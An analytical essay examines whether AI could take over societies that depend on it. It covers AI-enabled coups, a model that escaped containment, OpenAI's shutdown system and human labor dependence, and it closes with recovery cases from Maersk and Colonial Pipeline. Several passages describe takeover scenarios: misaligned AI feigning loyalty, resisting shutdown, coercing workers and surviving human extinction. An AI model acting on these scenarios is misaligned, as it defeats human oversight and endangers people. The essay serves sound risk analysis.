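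Even in organizations without computers, officials delay orders, misunderstand them, or quietly do what they think is better. Before Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, became president, Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower would give orders from his desk and nothing would happen. Reliable software could carry out a mayor's orders more exactly than any staff and report the results more accurately. Automation can therefore strengthen formal authority or weaken it, depending on whether the systems follow orders and whose orders they follow.

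### When nobody has to agree

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote, examines how one person or a small group could seize a state using AI that obeys them and is much more capable than that of 2025. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Forethought expects that a leader whose soldiers and clerks were machines would no longer have to worry about refused orders. Strikes and civil disobedience may also stop working, because AI could do the jobs of the people who walk out.

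The same applies to resistance against AI. People who went on strike to stop a hostile AI system would have far less leverage than the Ulster strikers if machines were already doing the work. They would still have their votes and legal rights, but would have lost one way to enforce them.

A leader might acquire obedient machines without breaking any rules. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military rushes to buy robots because tensions with a rival are rising. The manufacturers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, who is the commander in chief, without making clear which takes priority if the two conflict. The whole army would not have to be automated, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In another scenario, officers hack an AI system that most of the military uses for advice and use it to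 tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded, so soldiers who might have refused to go along believe they are alone.

A coup by people could lead to an AI takeover, though it isn't one itself. Forethought points out that plotters might rely on misaligned systems that only pretend to be loyal, in which case the coup might succeed only until the systems took power for themselves. By then, the coup would have removed many of the people and institutions that could have stopped them.

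Skeptics can reasonably reply that most of this study assumes AI that does what someone tells it to do, which is how they have always said AI behaves. If a system is obedient enough to carry out a coup for a general, the general can also switch it off. That does not protect everyone else in the country, but it is a different danger from the one the lowered-threshold thesis describes.

Some of Forethought's remedies would make AI less obedient. It recommends training systems to follow the law and refuse to take part in a coup, and dividing control of military AI among several officials. It acknowledges that people may be reluctant to let machines judge whether an order is legal. Military AI that can refuse unlawful orders can also refuse lawful ones, either by mistake or, if it is misaligned, deliberately.

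### The last Merovingians

The Merovingian dynasty ruled the Franks, in what is now France, Belgium and western Germany, from the fifth century until 751. For much of the dynasty's last century, the kings held the title but most of the power belonged to the mayor of the palace, an official who had originally run the royal household. Several kings after 639 inherited the throne as children, and other people governed for them. The mayors gave out land and offices in the king's name, but the nobles who received them credited the mayors. In 687 Pippin of Herstal, mayor of the eastern kingdom, defeated his western rivals at the battle of Tertry, and his family dominated the Franks for most of the years that followed.

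The scholar Einhard later described a Merovingian king with long hair and a beard who sat on the throne, received ambassadors and gave them the answers he had been taught to give. Einhard served the family that had replaced the Merovingians, so he had reason to make them look ridiculous, and surviving documents suggest that the kings' decline was less complete than he claimed. In about 710, the court of King Childebert III ruled against the mayor of the palace in a dispute over market tolls.

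The title protected the dynasty even after the kings had lost their power. In the 650s a mayor called Grimoald had his own son made king, and Frankish rivals killed Grimoald for it. Charles Martel, Pippin's son, ruled without a king for his last four years, but in 743 his sons thought it wise to put another Merovingian, Childeric III, on the throne. One of them, also called Pippin, took the crown only in 751, after asking the pope whether a king without power should keep the title. He cut off Childeric's long hair and sent him to a monastery.

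The Frankish mayors of the palace eventually wanted the crown, and law and custom denied it to them for about a hundred years, but they governed anyway. An AI system might never want a title, in which case legal barriers to holding one would be no obstacle.

Kulveit gave Davidson the more recent example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax department, which descends from medieval customs collectors. The king once had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the money, but today he has practically no say in either. Kulveit thinks a state's AI systems might similarly serve the state as an institution, while the officials in charge of the state merely approve whatever the systems produce. Davidson asked why officials would let that happen when they could see it coming and change the systems' goals.

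Another participant objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled in 1688. Later kings gave up power peacefully, partly because they knew what had happened to Charles and James. If AI followed this pattern, it would seize a few countries by force and the rest would then surrender, which would be much like an ordinary takeover.

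The Merovingian case only partly supports that objection. Violence was common, and nobles murdered Childeric II in 675 after he tried to rule firmly. But noble families mostly fought each other for control of the king, and none of them had to defeat the monarchy itself. Companies and politicians competing to control powerful AI could likewise leave the constitution unchanged while the offices it describes came to matter less.

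Owners of AI have options that the kings lacked. A king who wanted a different mayor had to choose from powerful families that had their own armies and, in most cases, the same ambitions. A town can, at least in principle, study its software's records, have someone retrain it, or buy a replacement from a company with no interest in running the town. These options could help a lot if people keep them usable. But the Merovingians lost their power gradually, and a boy king in 650 could hardly have known which of his mayor's favors would matter in 751.

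### What a government can order

Governments have much stronger legal powers over essential services than ordinary customers do. In England and Wales, the Water Industry Act 1991 allows a minister to direct water companies in a civil emergency or for national security. If a company seriously fails in its main duties or can't pay its debts, the High Court can appoint a special administrator to keep the water flowing until the business has a secure future or a new owner. Many public contracts include *step-in rights*, which let the customer run the service temporarily if the supplier fails. A government can also nationalize the supplier, as Britain did with the bank Northern Rock in February 2008, the day after the necessary law passed.

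These powers can work quickly. On April 12, 2025, the British Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a single day to save two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. The government feared that British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, would let them run out of raw materials, and a furnace that goes cold may never work again. The act allowed a minister to order a steel company to keep its equipment running. If the company refused, officials could enter the site, by force if necessary, and run the equipment themselves. The government found enough raw materials, and the furnaces stayed lit.

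But this succeeded because of the steelworkers as well as the new law. Thousands of them knew how to run the plant and very much wanted it to stay open. According to news reports, some had turned away Jingye executives that morning. If the owner's software had run the furnaces, the minister would still have had the right to enter the control room, but might have found nobody there who could run the plant.

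A special administrator at a water company has the same advantage, because the company's engineers normally keep working for whoever is in charge. If the plant runs on AI that the government no longer trusts, the administrator takes over the equipment but has to find other operators immediately. The law can transfer the plant quickly, but it can't supply operators if nobody has the skills. Emergency powers would shorten the replacement time only if governments prepared in advance, for example by requiring plants to keep manual controls and store a tested copy of older software where the current system can't alter it.

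National borders also limit legal authority. British police can enter a water plant in Yorkshire, but if the model that runs it is on a computer in Virginia, a British minister can only ask the American authorities for help with the model itself. The British government could still order the plant to disconnect from the model, but whether the disruption was tolerable would depend on what the plant could do without it.

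Governments also have to obey the law. When President Truman seized most of America's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the owners sued, and within two months the Supreme Court made him give the mills back. Courts that protect owners from governments are valuable, but they could also delay government action against a provider that didn't know, or wouldn't admit, that its system was misaligned.

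### Thirty-five seconds

In 2026 some AI companies tried, with reason, to make sure their systems would stop when people told them to. In September a research model at OpenAI misbehaved, and a person had acknowledged an alert about it. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

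In November OpenAI described a central system that tracks its research jobs and can halt them. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how this works. Monitoring models read the reasoning and follow the actions of a model in training, and they can raise an alert or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The delay occurs because this check relies on briefly stored answers, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

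If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs stop by default. This directly addresses the kind of failure that happened in September, and a model can't keep running just by disabling the switch. It is about as close as anyone has come to a stop order that takes effect without a person having to carry it out.

The 35 seconds begin when a person or monitoring system decides to stop the model, so the figure does not show that the decision would come in time. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI's public services have separate emergency arrangements. Control Room also couldn't stop a copy that had reached somebody else's computers, or an open-weight model that a town had downloaded. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published later the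 same month, describes other safeguards, including isolating models during research and monitoring them closely when employees use them.

A research laboratory can also let everything stop by default. If Control Room fails overnight, some experiments finish late. A water plant built the same way would cut off the town whenever its safety switch broke, so engineers would want the plant to keep running, which would also leave a hostile system in place. OpenAI's system shows that a company can stop a model quickly when little depends on it. Stopping a model is difficult when a town depends on it for water. If the town had five days of water and a nine-day wait for a substitute, it would hardly matter whether the switch took 35 seconds or an hour.

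To influence how the models themselves respond, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September that forbids its own AI models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning, as reported by Bishop (2026) in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. THE Journal, a technology magazine, reported that the code ranks human control above finishing a task and that Microsoft had not yet used it in training.

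So the draft is evidence of what Microsoft wants, but not yet of how any model behaves. Training might instill the rule well, or it might produce models that accept shutdown only when they appear to be in a test. The code also doesn't apply to other companies' models. If the code worked, it would remove an important route to takeover, because a system that lets people switch it off can't use the delay to protect itself. The town would still need another source of water, and the outage would be expensive, but the system wouldn't be resisting the shutdown.

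Such a rule must also specify whose orders count. Letting anyone at the water plant shut down the software would make sabotage easy. If only the mayor can do it, the council has no way to act when the mayor is the problem. Forethought prefers that several officials share control of the most dangerous systems, at least in the military. That makes it harder for one person to misuse the systems, but stopping them can take longer if every official has to agree. A town could avoid some of this delay by requiring several signatures to give the software more authority and only one to take authority away.

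## How much do AI systems depend on human workers?

Even if a hostile AI system could ignore every order to shut down, it would still need electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips, all of which people help supply in 2026. Skeptics of the lowered-threshold thesis conclude that a system that wrecked human society, or turned everyone against it, would soon lose these supplies. For example, if the software at a town's water plant cut off the water, workers at the power station could cut off the electricity the software runs on.

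If AI systems also depend on human workers, people who worry about dependence on AI are looking at only half of the relationship. In Emerson's theory of power, one side's advantage comes from the difference in how much each depends on the other. How much AI's need for workers protects people depends largely on how many it needs and how soon it would deteriorate without them.

### From the mine to the data center

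AI chips start as quartz, which refiners turn into very pure silicon. Manufacturers melt the silicon, grow it into large crystals and slice them into wafers. The crucibles that hold the melted silicon require unusually pure quartz, most of which comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. When Hurricane Helene hit the town in September 2024, mining stopped and could not fully recover until crews repaired roads and power lines.

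Machines then use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on the most advanced wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Each has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML stations its own engineers at customers' plants to keep the machines working. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. Automated carriers already move wafers around its plants, so much of the human work is maintaining the equipment and diagnosing problems. Other workers package the chips, attach memory and build them into servers.

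AI systems also depend on the workers who construct buildings for their servers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports an estimate that construction related to data centers had 319,000 more American jobs in late 2026 than the general trend in construction since 2022 would suggest. In June, the estimate was 212,000. These figures are based on a comparison with a trend, not a count of people on building sites, and the work ends when the buildings are finished.

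Electricians are especially hard to replace. An electricians' union cited by Fortune (2026) says electrical work accounts for 45 to 70 percent of the cost of building a data center, and the news site Quartz reports that an apprentice needs four or five years to qualify. In Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI's Stargate project has a data center, a builder told The Texas Tribune that houses were taking two months longer to build than before the data centers came.

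A data center needs far fewer people to run than to build. Quartz reports that the Abilene site's developers are contractually required to create at least 57 permanent full-time jobs. The site may employ many more, and the figure leaves out the workers elsewhere who supply fuel, repair power lines and make replacement parts. Still, the construction boom is better evidence that AI needs people to grow than that it needs them to keep running for another month.

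People also do much of the work on the software. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had automated parts of AI research and development, but that people remained involved. It found no significant overall acceleration of the work. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

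Both could be right, because AI can do a lot of useful work that people still direct. Google's finding also doesn't show how much the AI could do without engineers, since a company may keep people involved in work that AI could do alone. A hostile system wouldn't need a better successor to keep operating, so research may be the human work it could most easily go without.

### Why killing everyone might be suicide

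In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied that both sides can lose a conflict, since an AI that killed everyone while society was organized roughly as it is now would probably doom itself too.

AI systems need electricity, and people run the power plants while other people make replacement parts. AI Impacts estimates that the graphics chips AI runs on last about five to seven years, and only a few companies can carry out each step of making them. Much of what their engineers know comes from apprenticeship and experience, and other organizations have found it hard to copy.

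A sufficiently intelligent system might work all this out for itself, but it couldn't be confident of that without trying. AI Impacts thinks the system would be taking an unacceptable risk if it staked its whole future on untested skills. It could practice first, but people would notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid much more easily than they would discover that it was lying about its goals.

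AI Impacts' argument applies to systems with long-term goals, because they would have to survive to pursue them. A system without such goals might not care about surviving, but it would also have less reason to kill everyone. AI Impacts acknowledges that murder-suicide remains possible, as it is among people.

A reader objected that AI Impacts hadn't tried to solve these problems from the AI's point of view and had therefore missed obvious ways around some of them. In one example, everyone has died and one very capable system still has a solar panel, some batteries and two good robots. It doesn't need the grid, because it can gather chips and panels from empty houses and data centers and use them to run more copies of itself. Chips may last for decades if they stay cool and clean, so the copies would have a long time to learn how to make new ones. They could use simple, slow machines that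 no company would choose today because the resulting chips would cost too much.

This scenario is a good reply to the claim that AI would need to rebuild the whole chip industry before its present chips wore out. But it assumes that robots can do a skilled technician's work and that the AI can run on whatever computers they find. If the AI needed a large data center, it would probably have days or weeks, rather than decades, before the grid failed. AI Impacts' argument is therefore strong for the AI systems of 2026 and gets weaker as capable robots become common.

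AI Impacts' point about detection may also get weaker because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to let AI run their factories, and they will test carefully whether it can. A secret chip factory would be very suspicious, but a hostile system might gain the skills it needed openly, with everyone's approval.

### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, has tried to define when AI would no longer need people, using the term *self-sufficient AI*. If every human suddenly died, a self-sufficient population of AI systems could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely, using the chips, power plants, factories and robots it already had.

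AI systems that avoided a shutdown would still have to repair and eventually replace everything they ran on. At first they might run more copies of themselves by making their software more efficient, but to keep growing they would need to mine quartz, make wafers and chips, and build data centers and power stations. Over time they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with pollution from their own factories, and prepare for dangers such as solar storms.

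Cotra's definition depends on both how capable AI is and where people have put it to work. A system might know how to run a power station but have no robots in place to do it. Cotra thinks regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks will delay automation by no more than a couple of years after AI is capable enough, because AI companies and their suppliers will race to automate.

In January 2026 she wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. On this forecast, if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably carry on for centuries. She also expects a period when AI does most of the research, robots are common, and nobody is sure whether the few remaining human workers are essential.

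Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes *Understanding AI*, thinks this is far too soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate was fifty years, and he thought there was a 10 or 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

### Hands and repairs

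Lee accepts that AI might be intelligent enough within ten years, but his main doubts are about robots' bodies. Robots can dance, which is mostly physics, but picking up a fragile object takes exactly the right amount of force. Human hands have many touch sensors and move very precisely, and Lee doesn't think today's robots come close. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, as she thinks self-driving cars were. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful without any improvement in their hands.

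Durability may be a bigger problem. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Lee's favorite example is Starship, a company whose small delivery robots he saw carrying lunches around George Mason University. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots still weren't everywhere. He guesses that repairs, human labor and thin profits slowed its expansion.

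The number of people AI needs depends partly on how much repair work its robots require. Suppose a million robots keep AI's power plants and factories running, and one technician can repair ten robots a week. If every robot breaks down once a week, they need 100,000 technicians. If each breaks down once a year, they need about 1,900. Robots might eventually repair each other, but they would have to be good at repair, which is one of the more difficult jobs in the factory.

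Lee also expects people and machines to keep working together because it is cheaper. A robot bolted to the floor can do most of a job if a person brings it the parts, and a self-driving truck can cross the country if a person unloads it. Companies might therefore automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and still have little reason to automate the rest.

### How fast robots could multiply

Cotra asked whether people should simply extend the trend if good robots existed and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that falling costs are quite predictable once mass production has started. But he thought going from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots would take another ten to twenty years.

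*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Annual output had been doubling every six months. At that pace, it would reach ten million robots in less than five years; doubling once a year, it would take a little over nine. Denain and Rivière distrust the recent pace as a guide to future growth because output started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity.

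Denain and Rivière also considered what would happen if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027 and demand was practically unlimited. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West, although Western companies could convert car factories faster. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world made enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière thought manufacturers could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

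This makes Cotra's timetable look more reasonable than it might seem from the number of robots today. But Denain and Rivière assume that the robots can do the work, which Lee doubts, and that people manage and staff the expansion. Producing ten million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and another 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers. The study mostly leaves out robots that build other robots, which could speed up the expansion later.

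Cotra and Lee both think AI could become self-sufficient without robots whose hands match a human's. Lee suggested that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines with bigger knobs. Cotra thinks AI might skip humanoid robots by inventing tiny, perhaps partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find something that works, but thinks it might take decades.

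### What chip workers know

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left behind their machines and textbooks. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to get the plants running again. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has fully written down, such as which settings prevent a certain fault.

TSMC's experience in Arizona gives this some support. In 2023 the company delayed production at its first plant there, saying it couldn't find enough workers with the skills to install the equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help. The plant was making advanced chips by early 2025. So a new site can gain the knowledge fairly quickly when people who have it go there, but in Lee's example there would be nobody to send.

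Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge before anyone disappears, because automating the work would be profitable. Future systems might also be better at learning unfamiliar jobs. They could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

Lee wasn't sure that replacing the remaining workers in chip plants would be so profitable. He thought plants had already automated most of the routine work, and that replacing the people who were left would save their salaries but not necessarily produce chips much faster. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that a shortage of trained people makes it hard to build new plants, particularly outside Taiwan. Cotra agreed that this was the bigger incentive to automate, since AI companies already wanted more chips than TSMC could make. Lee accepted that companies would try to automate for this reason.

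Collier also asked about the thousands of other industries that supply chip plants and power stations, where the incentive to train a specialized system may be much smaller. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will do most of this work, much as a single language model learned to write essays, answer history questions and program. Whether robots can learn this broadly may be the most important difference between the forecasts. If they can, they could take over thousands of small jobs at about the same time. Lee's estimate of fifty years is easier to believe if each job needs its own machine and years of adjustment.

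They largely agree on what to watch over the next few years, including how many humanoid robots companies make and how much the robots cost to repair. Cotra would also like a detailed survey of the work people still do for AI, from mines to power plants. Without one, both forecasts rely heavily on analogies with technologies such as self-driving cars and language models.

### Control without self-sufficiency

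AI systems would have to be self-sufficient to survive human extinction, but they might not have to be self-sufficient to rule. Dictators have always depended on other people. Stalin relied on millions of people who feared or hated him to run the Soviet railways and grow food. Cotra thinks AI systems might likewise take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

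The simplest way to get people to work is to pay them. An electrician who replaces a cable at a data center doesn't need to know or approve of what the computers are doing. Someone who found out might quit, but if the AI left wages, shops and courts much as they were, many people might never find out, and others might keep working because they needed the money. The AI would then depend on the human economy and have good reason to keep it running.

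AI could also force people to work. Stalin's secret police made imprisoned engineers design aircraft, and Andrei Tupolev's design bureau in a Moscow prison produced one of the best Soviet bombers of the Second World War. But forced labor is less reliable than paid work. Concentration camp prisoners who built V-2 rockets for Nazi Germany sabotaged some of them, at terrible risk, and workers in a chip plant would have many chances to ruin a wafer without anyone noticing.

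AI Impacts thought that coercing or persuading everyone with the relevant skills would be much harder than winning over a small, chosen group. The necessary people live in many countries and have different loyalties. But this argument depends on how many people AI would need, and that number may change.

Needing human labor makes extermination less attractive to a hostile AI. But as Bales argued, it could also give the AI a motive to control people.

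### Thousands or tens of millions

Lee and Cotra think AI could rule this way well before it was self-sufficient. Lee described a society where AI makes all the important decisions and tells people what to do through earpieces, while head-mounted cameras let it see their work. He thought this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace people, but he hoped nobody would put up with it.

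Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many human workers AI systems would need. Cotra first suggested a thousand unskilled workers, and Lee said it would be more like tens of millions. She then explained that she was imagining a future in which millions of robots did most of the physical work and only thousands of people filled the gaps. Lee still found that implausible, because the gaps would be all over the world. Someone would have to be at a particular mine in Chile when its machines couldn't handle a problem, and someone else would have to crawl under a building to connect a cable. He wasn't sure whether the total was millions, or tens or hundreds of millions.

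Cotra and Lee disagree about the future. Cotra also guessed that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee didn't dispute it. Nobody has counted them, and the total depends on whom to include. An electrician at a power plant clearly counts, but the electrician also needs farmers, doctors and people who repair the roads.

If AI needs 20 million workers and 25 million people have the right skills, it fails if more than a fifth of them refuse. If it needs only 5,000 workers and 500,000 people could do the job, it fails only if more than 99 percent refuse. A general strike might work in the first case but would be almost hopeless in the second, because a hostile AI could probably find 5,000 people who were greedy, frightened or sympathetic. Cotra thinks a small number of defectors or coerced workers becomes a serious concern once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people.

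However, needing only a small number of workers doesn't help AI if those workers can't stand in for each other. An engineer who services ASML's machines can't run a mine in Chile. If only a hundred people know how to do an essential job, they could stop everything by all refusing to do it, though it would be easier to bribe or threaten a hundred people than a million.

### Who can wait longer

As long as people and AI need each other, a conflict could end in a standoff, because each side could ruin the other but neither would gain from it. Suppose AI runs a region's water plants, and people run the power stations that supply the AI's data center. If the AI cut off the water, towns would have the five days of *holding-out time* from the earlier example. People could respond by cutting the data center's power, and its backup generators might have fuel for two days. But then nothing would run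 the water plants, and finding a substitute would take nine days, which is longer than the towns could hold out.

A standoff like this is safer for people than having no leverage, but it leaves the hostile system running. To get anything more, one side has to convince the other that it can wait longer, which depends heavily on what the other side has to do without. If people stopped making chips that last six years on average, the AI might lose about a sixth of its computing power each year, and it could use the rest for the things it cared about most. A chip embargo would be far too slow to settle a dispute over a water plant, because a town can't wait years for its water. Cutting the electricity might settle it in days.

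A threat is also more believable if carrying it out wouldn't hurt whoever makes it. A hostile AI that blacked out a whole country would probably shut down many of its own computers, but it could close one town's water plant without losing any. People could stop a hostile AI by disconnecting one data center, without blacking out the city around it, if they knew where the system was running and it had no copies elsewhere. Threats of small-scale harm are therefore more believable than threats to destroy civilization, and the skeptics' argument applies less to them.

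People die within days without water, whereas an AI system can survive a power cut as files on a disk and start again years later. But a system that is switched off can't defend itself, and people could use the time to delete it or study what went wrong. Waiting is safe for it only if other copies are still running, or if it can count on somebody to switch it back on.

People also have to stick together. In January 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, because Germany had fallen behind on its First World War reparations. The soldiers couldn't do the miners' jobs. The German government told workers not to cooperate and paid those who went on strike, and for months France got much less coal than before. But France brought in its own railway workers. Germany, meanwhile, had to do without much of the Ruhr's coal and steel, and it printed huge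 amounts of money to support the strikers. Germany gave up the resistance in September, when its currency was almost worthless.

The French needed German miners, but Germany needed the Ruhr even more. The workers also couldn't have held out for eight months without support from outside the region. People who stopped work to resist AI would likewise need somebody to feed and pay them, possibly without the banks and delivery systems that AI ran. But the French were extracting coal by known methods, while a hostile AI would have to keep a much more complicated industry running with workers who wanted it to fail.

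During a long standoff, each side could become less dependent on the other. People could train operators and install software from another source, and AI could build robots. Cotra suggests watching for AI doing this, because a system attempting a takeover would probably try to become more self-sufficient. But companies that order robots for ordinary reasons could also shift the balance toward AI, without any sign that a system planned to use them.

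### When human work adds nothing

In a later essay for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three stages in which AI stops depending on people, based on what would happen to an industry's output if people stopped working in it. In every major industry today, output would fall to zero. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines can produce something without people, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would, and *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left.

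Suppose people and AI together make 1,000 chips a day. Today, production would stop if the people left. At adequacy, the AI might make ten chips a day by itself. At parity, it might make 400 without people, while people without AI would make only 300. At supremacy, it might make 1,050 without people, because it would no longer have to spend time and money working around them. Cotra compares supremacy to chess, where a human partner now adds nothing to a strong program.

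Cotra applies these stages to AI research and to *AI production*, meaning everything that goes into making and running AI systems, including chips, factories and power plants. She thinks AI research is very close to adequacy and might reach parity a couple of years later, then supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. After that, she expects progress in production to depend mainly on installing AI in enough places and building enough robots. Lee's doubts about hands, repairs and distant mines apply to this last step.

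AI Impacts' argument stops applying at about the point of adequacy in production, because AI could then survive without people. But in the example, the AI would still lose 99 percent of its chips by killing everyone, so people would have a lot to bargain with. They would have less at parity, when the AI could make 400 chips a day without them.

At *AI production supremacy*, people could no longer bargain with their labor, because production would go up if the last human workers at the chip plants went on strike. Cotra thinks machines would then be better than people at almost any physical task whose result an observer could check, from mining ore to launching a rocket. She expects every country to rely on a fully automated military by that stage, and thinks AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

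## How quickly have societies recovered from large digital failures?

AI systems were nowhere near that stage in 2026, so people could still switch one off and try to manage without it. Skeptics of the lowered-threshold thesis expect people would manage fairly well, because companies and countries have already lost computer systems they thought they couldn't do without. The town with the water plant was in trouble because its replacement time was nine days and it could hold out for only five. If real replacement times are often shorter than people expect, a hostile system has less to threaten them with.

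Nobody has yet had to replace a hostile AI system that ran an essential service, so the evidence comes from failures of ordinary software and a few short outages at AI companies.

### Maersk in 2017

On June 27, 2017, malicious software called NotPetya blacked out computer screens throughout the Copenhagen headquarters of Maersk, which carries about a fifth of the world's shipping containers. It had spread from Ukrainian accounting software that Maersk's Odessa office used. NotPetya was built to destroy data, although it looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Most of the damage took seven minutes, according to Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's security chief in 2018 (Dark Reading, *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*, 2019).

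The ships could still sail, but the ports couldn't unload them without knowing what was in the containers. The journalist Andy Greenberg told the podcast Darknet Diaries that 17 Maersk terminals shut down and that trucks lined up for miles outside them. The Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017) reported that affected terminals moved no cargo for up to two days and that the largest in Los Angeles stayed closed until July 1. Employees improvised with WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes.

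After the NotPetya infection, Maersk installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection* quotes Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as saying that this would normally take six months and that the company handled 80 percent of its usual volume by hand in the meantime. Supply Chain Dive gives a drop of only 2.5 percent for Maersk's container line, probably because that figure covers a longer period. Losing a fifth of ten days' cargo would reduce a quarter's total by about 2.2 percent.

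The ten days are the best evidence here that people overestimate replacement times, but they cover only the reinstallation. Maersk's chief executive said business was back to normal after two weeks, while Adam Banks, who led the technical response, said it took three months to get fully back online. Snabe put the damage at $250 million to $300 million. Banks put it at $700 million before counting lost revenue, in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025).

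Maersk had a lot of outside help. Deloitte and IBM supplied 10,000 people, in addition to Maersk's own technical staff of about 2,000. Partners and customers lent engineers, about 40 according to Darknet Diaries. Maersk trained sales and support staff to set up PCs so that the specialists could do other work. Even buying enough USB sticks to distribute the new software was difficult, because no store had thousands of them.

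Maersk was also lucky. Its network relied on a directory of every user, password and permission. The company kept more than a hundred copies that backed each other up, but they were all connected, and NotPetya destroyed nearly all of them. One survived because a power cut had taken it offline, and Banks thought this copy saved up to four weeks. Banks and Powell both said it was in Lagos, Nigeria. In Greenberg's account it was in Ghana, and the Ghanaian staff lacked visas for Britain, so they flew to Nigeria and handed the data to a colleague from London. That might explain how Lagos came into the story, but Banks remembered the power cut itself being in Lagos, so the accounts still partly conflict.

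Ukraine itself suffered more widely. Greenberg said that NotPetya shut down 22 banks, four hospitals in Kyiv alone and the entire postal service, which also paid out pensions. One man in Kyiv couldn't pay for the metro by card. His fallback was cash, but getting it also depended on the banks' computers, and he tried several dead cash machines before he found one that worked. He was soon wondering whether he had enough money to buy food for the week.

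### Colonial Pipeline in 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. On May 7, 2021, it found that a criminal group called DarkSide had locked some of its office computers and was demanding a ransom. The company itself shut down the whole pipeline as a precaution. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, later told senators that even a one percent chance that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls would have justified the shutdown (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022).

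Colonial restarted the pipeline at about 5 p.m. on May 12. It was delivering to every market the next day and reported normal levels on May 17, according to Colonial Pipeline's *Media Statement Update*. The Department of Energy's *Colonial Pipeline Cyber Incident* also gives May 13 as the date the company announced that the whole system had restarted.

During the shutdown, workers ran some of the smaller lines by hand, and from May 10 they also ran one of the main lines, between North Carolina and Maryland. By the evening of May 11 the company had delivered about 41 million gallons this way, roughly a tenth of what it would have moved at its normal rate of 100 million gallons a day. Blount said his staff had discussed running the whole pipeline by hand but decided that repairing the computers would be quicker.

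The government made the remaining fuel easier to move. According to the White House (2021), drivers could work longer hours, states could allow heavier tank trucks, and some areas could sell gasoline that didn't meet the usual environmental rules. Regulators also said they would not penalize Colonial for using emergency staff who lacked full qualifications. On May 13 the government let one company bring in fuel on a ship that American law would normally bar from the route, according to S&P Global's *US grants single Jones Act waiver to move fuel to East Coast* (2021).

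Panic buying made the shortage much worse. It was the main reason more than 1,000 filling stations had run dry by May 11, according to Bussewitz, Amy and Calvan (2021). One senator later put the total at nearly 16,000. A station with five days' supply would run out in less than two days if its customers bought three times as much as usual, although most of the fuel would still be nearby in their cars. How long a society can hold out therefore depends partly on whether people expect to run out.

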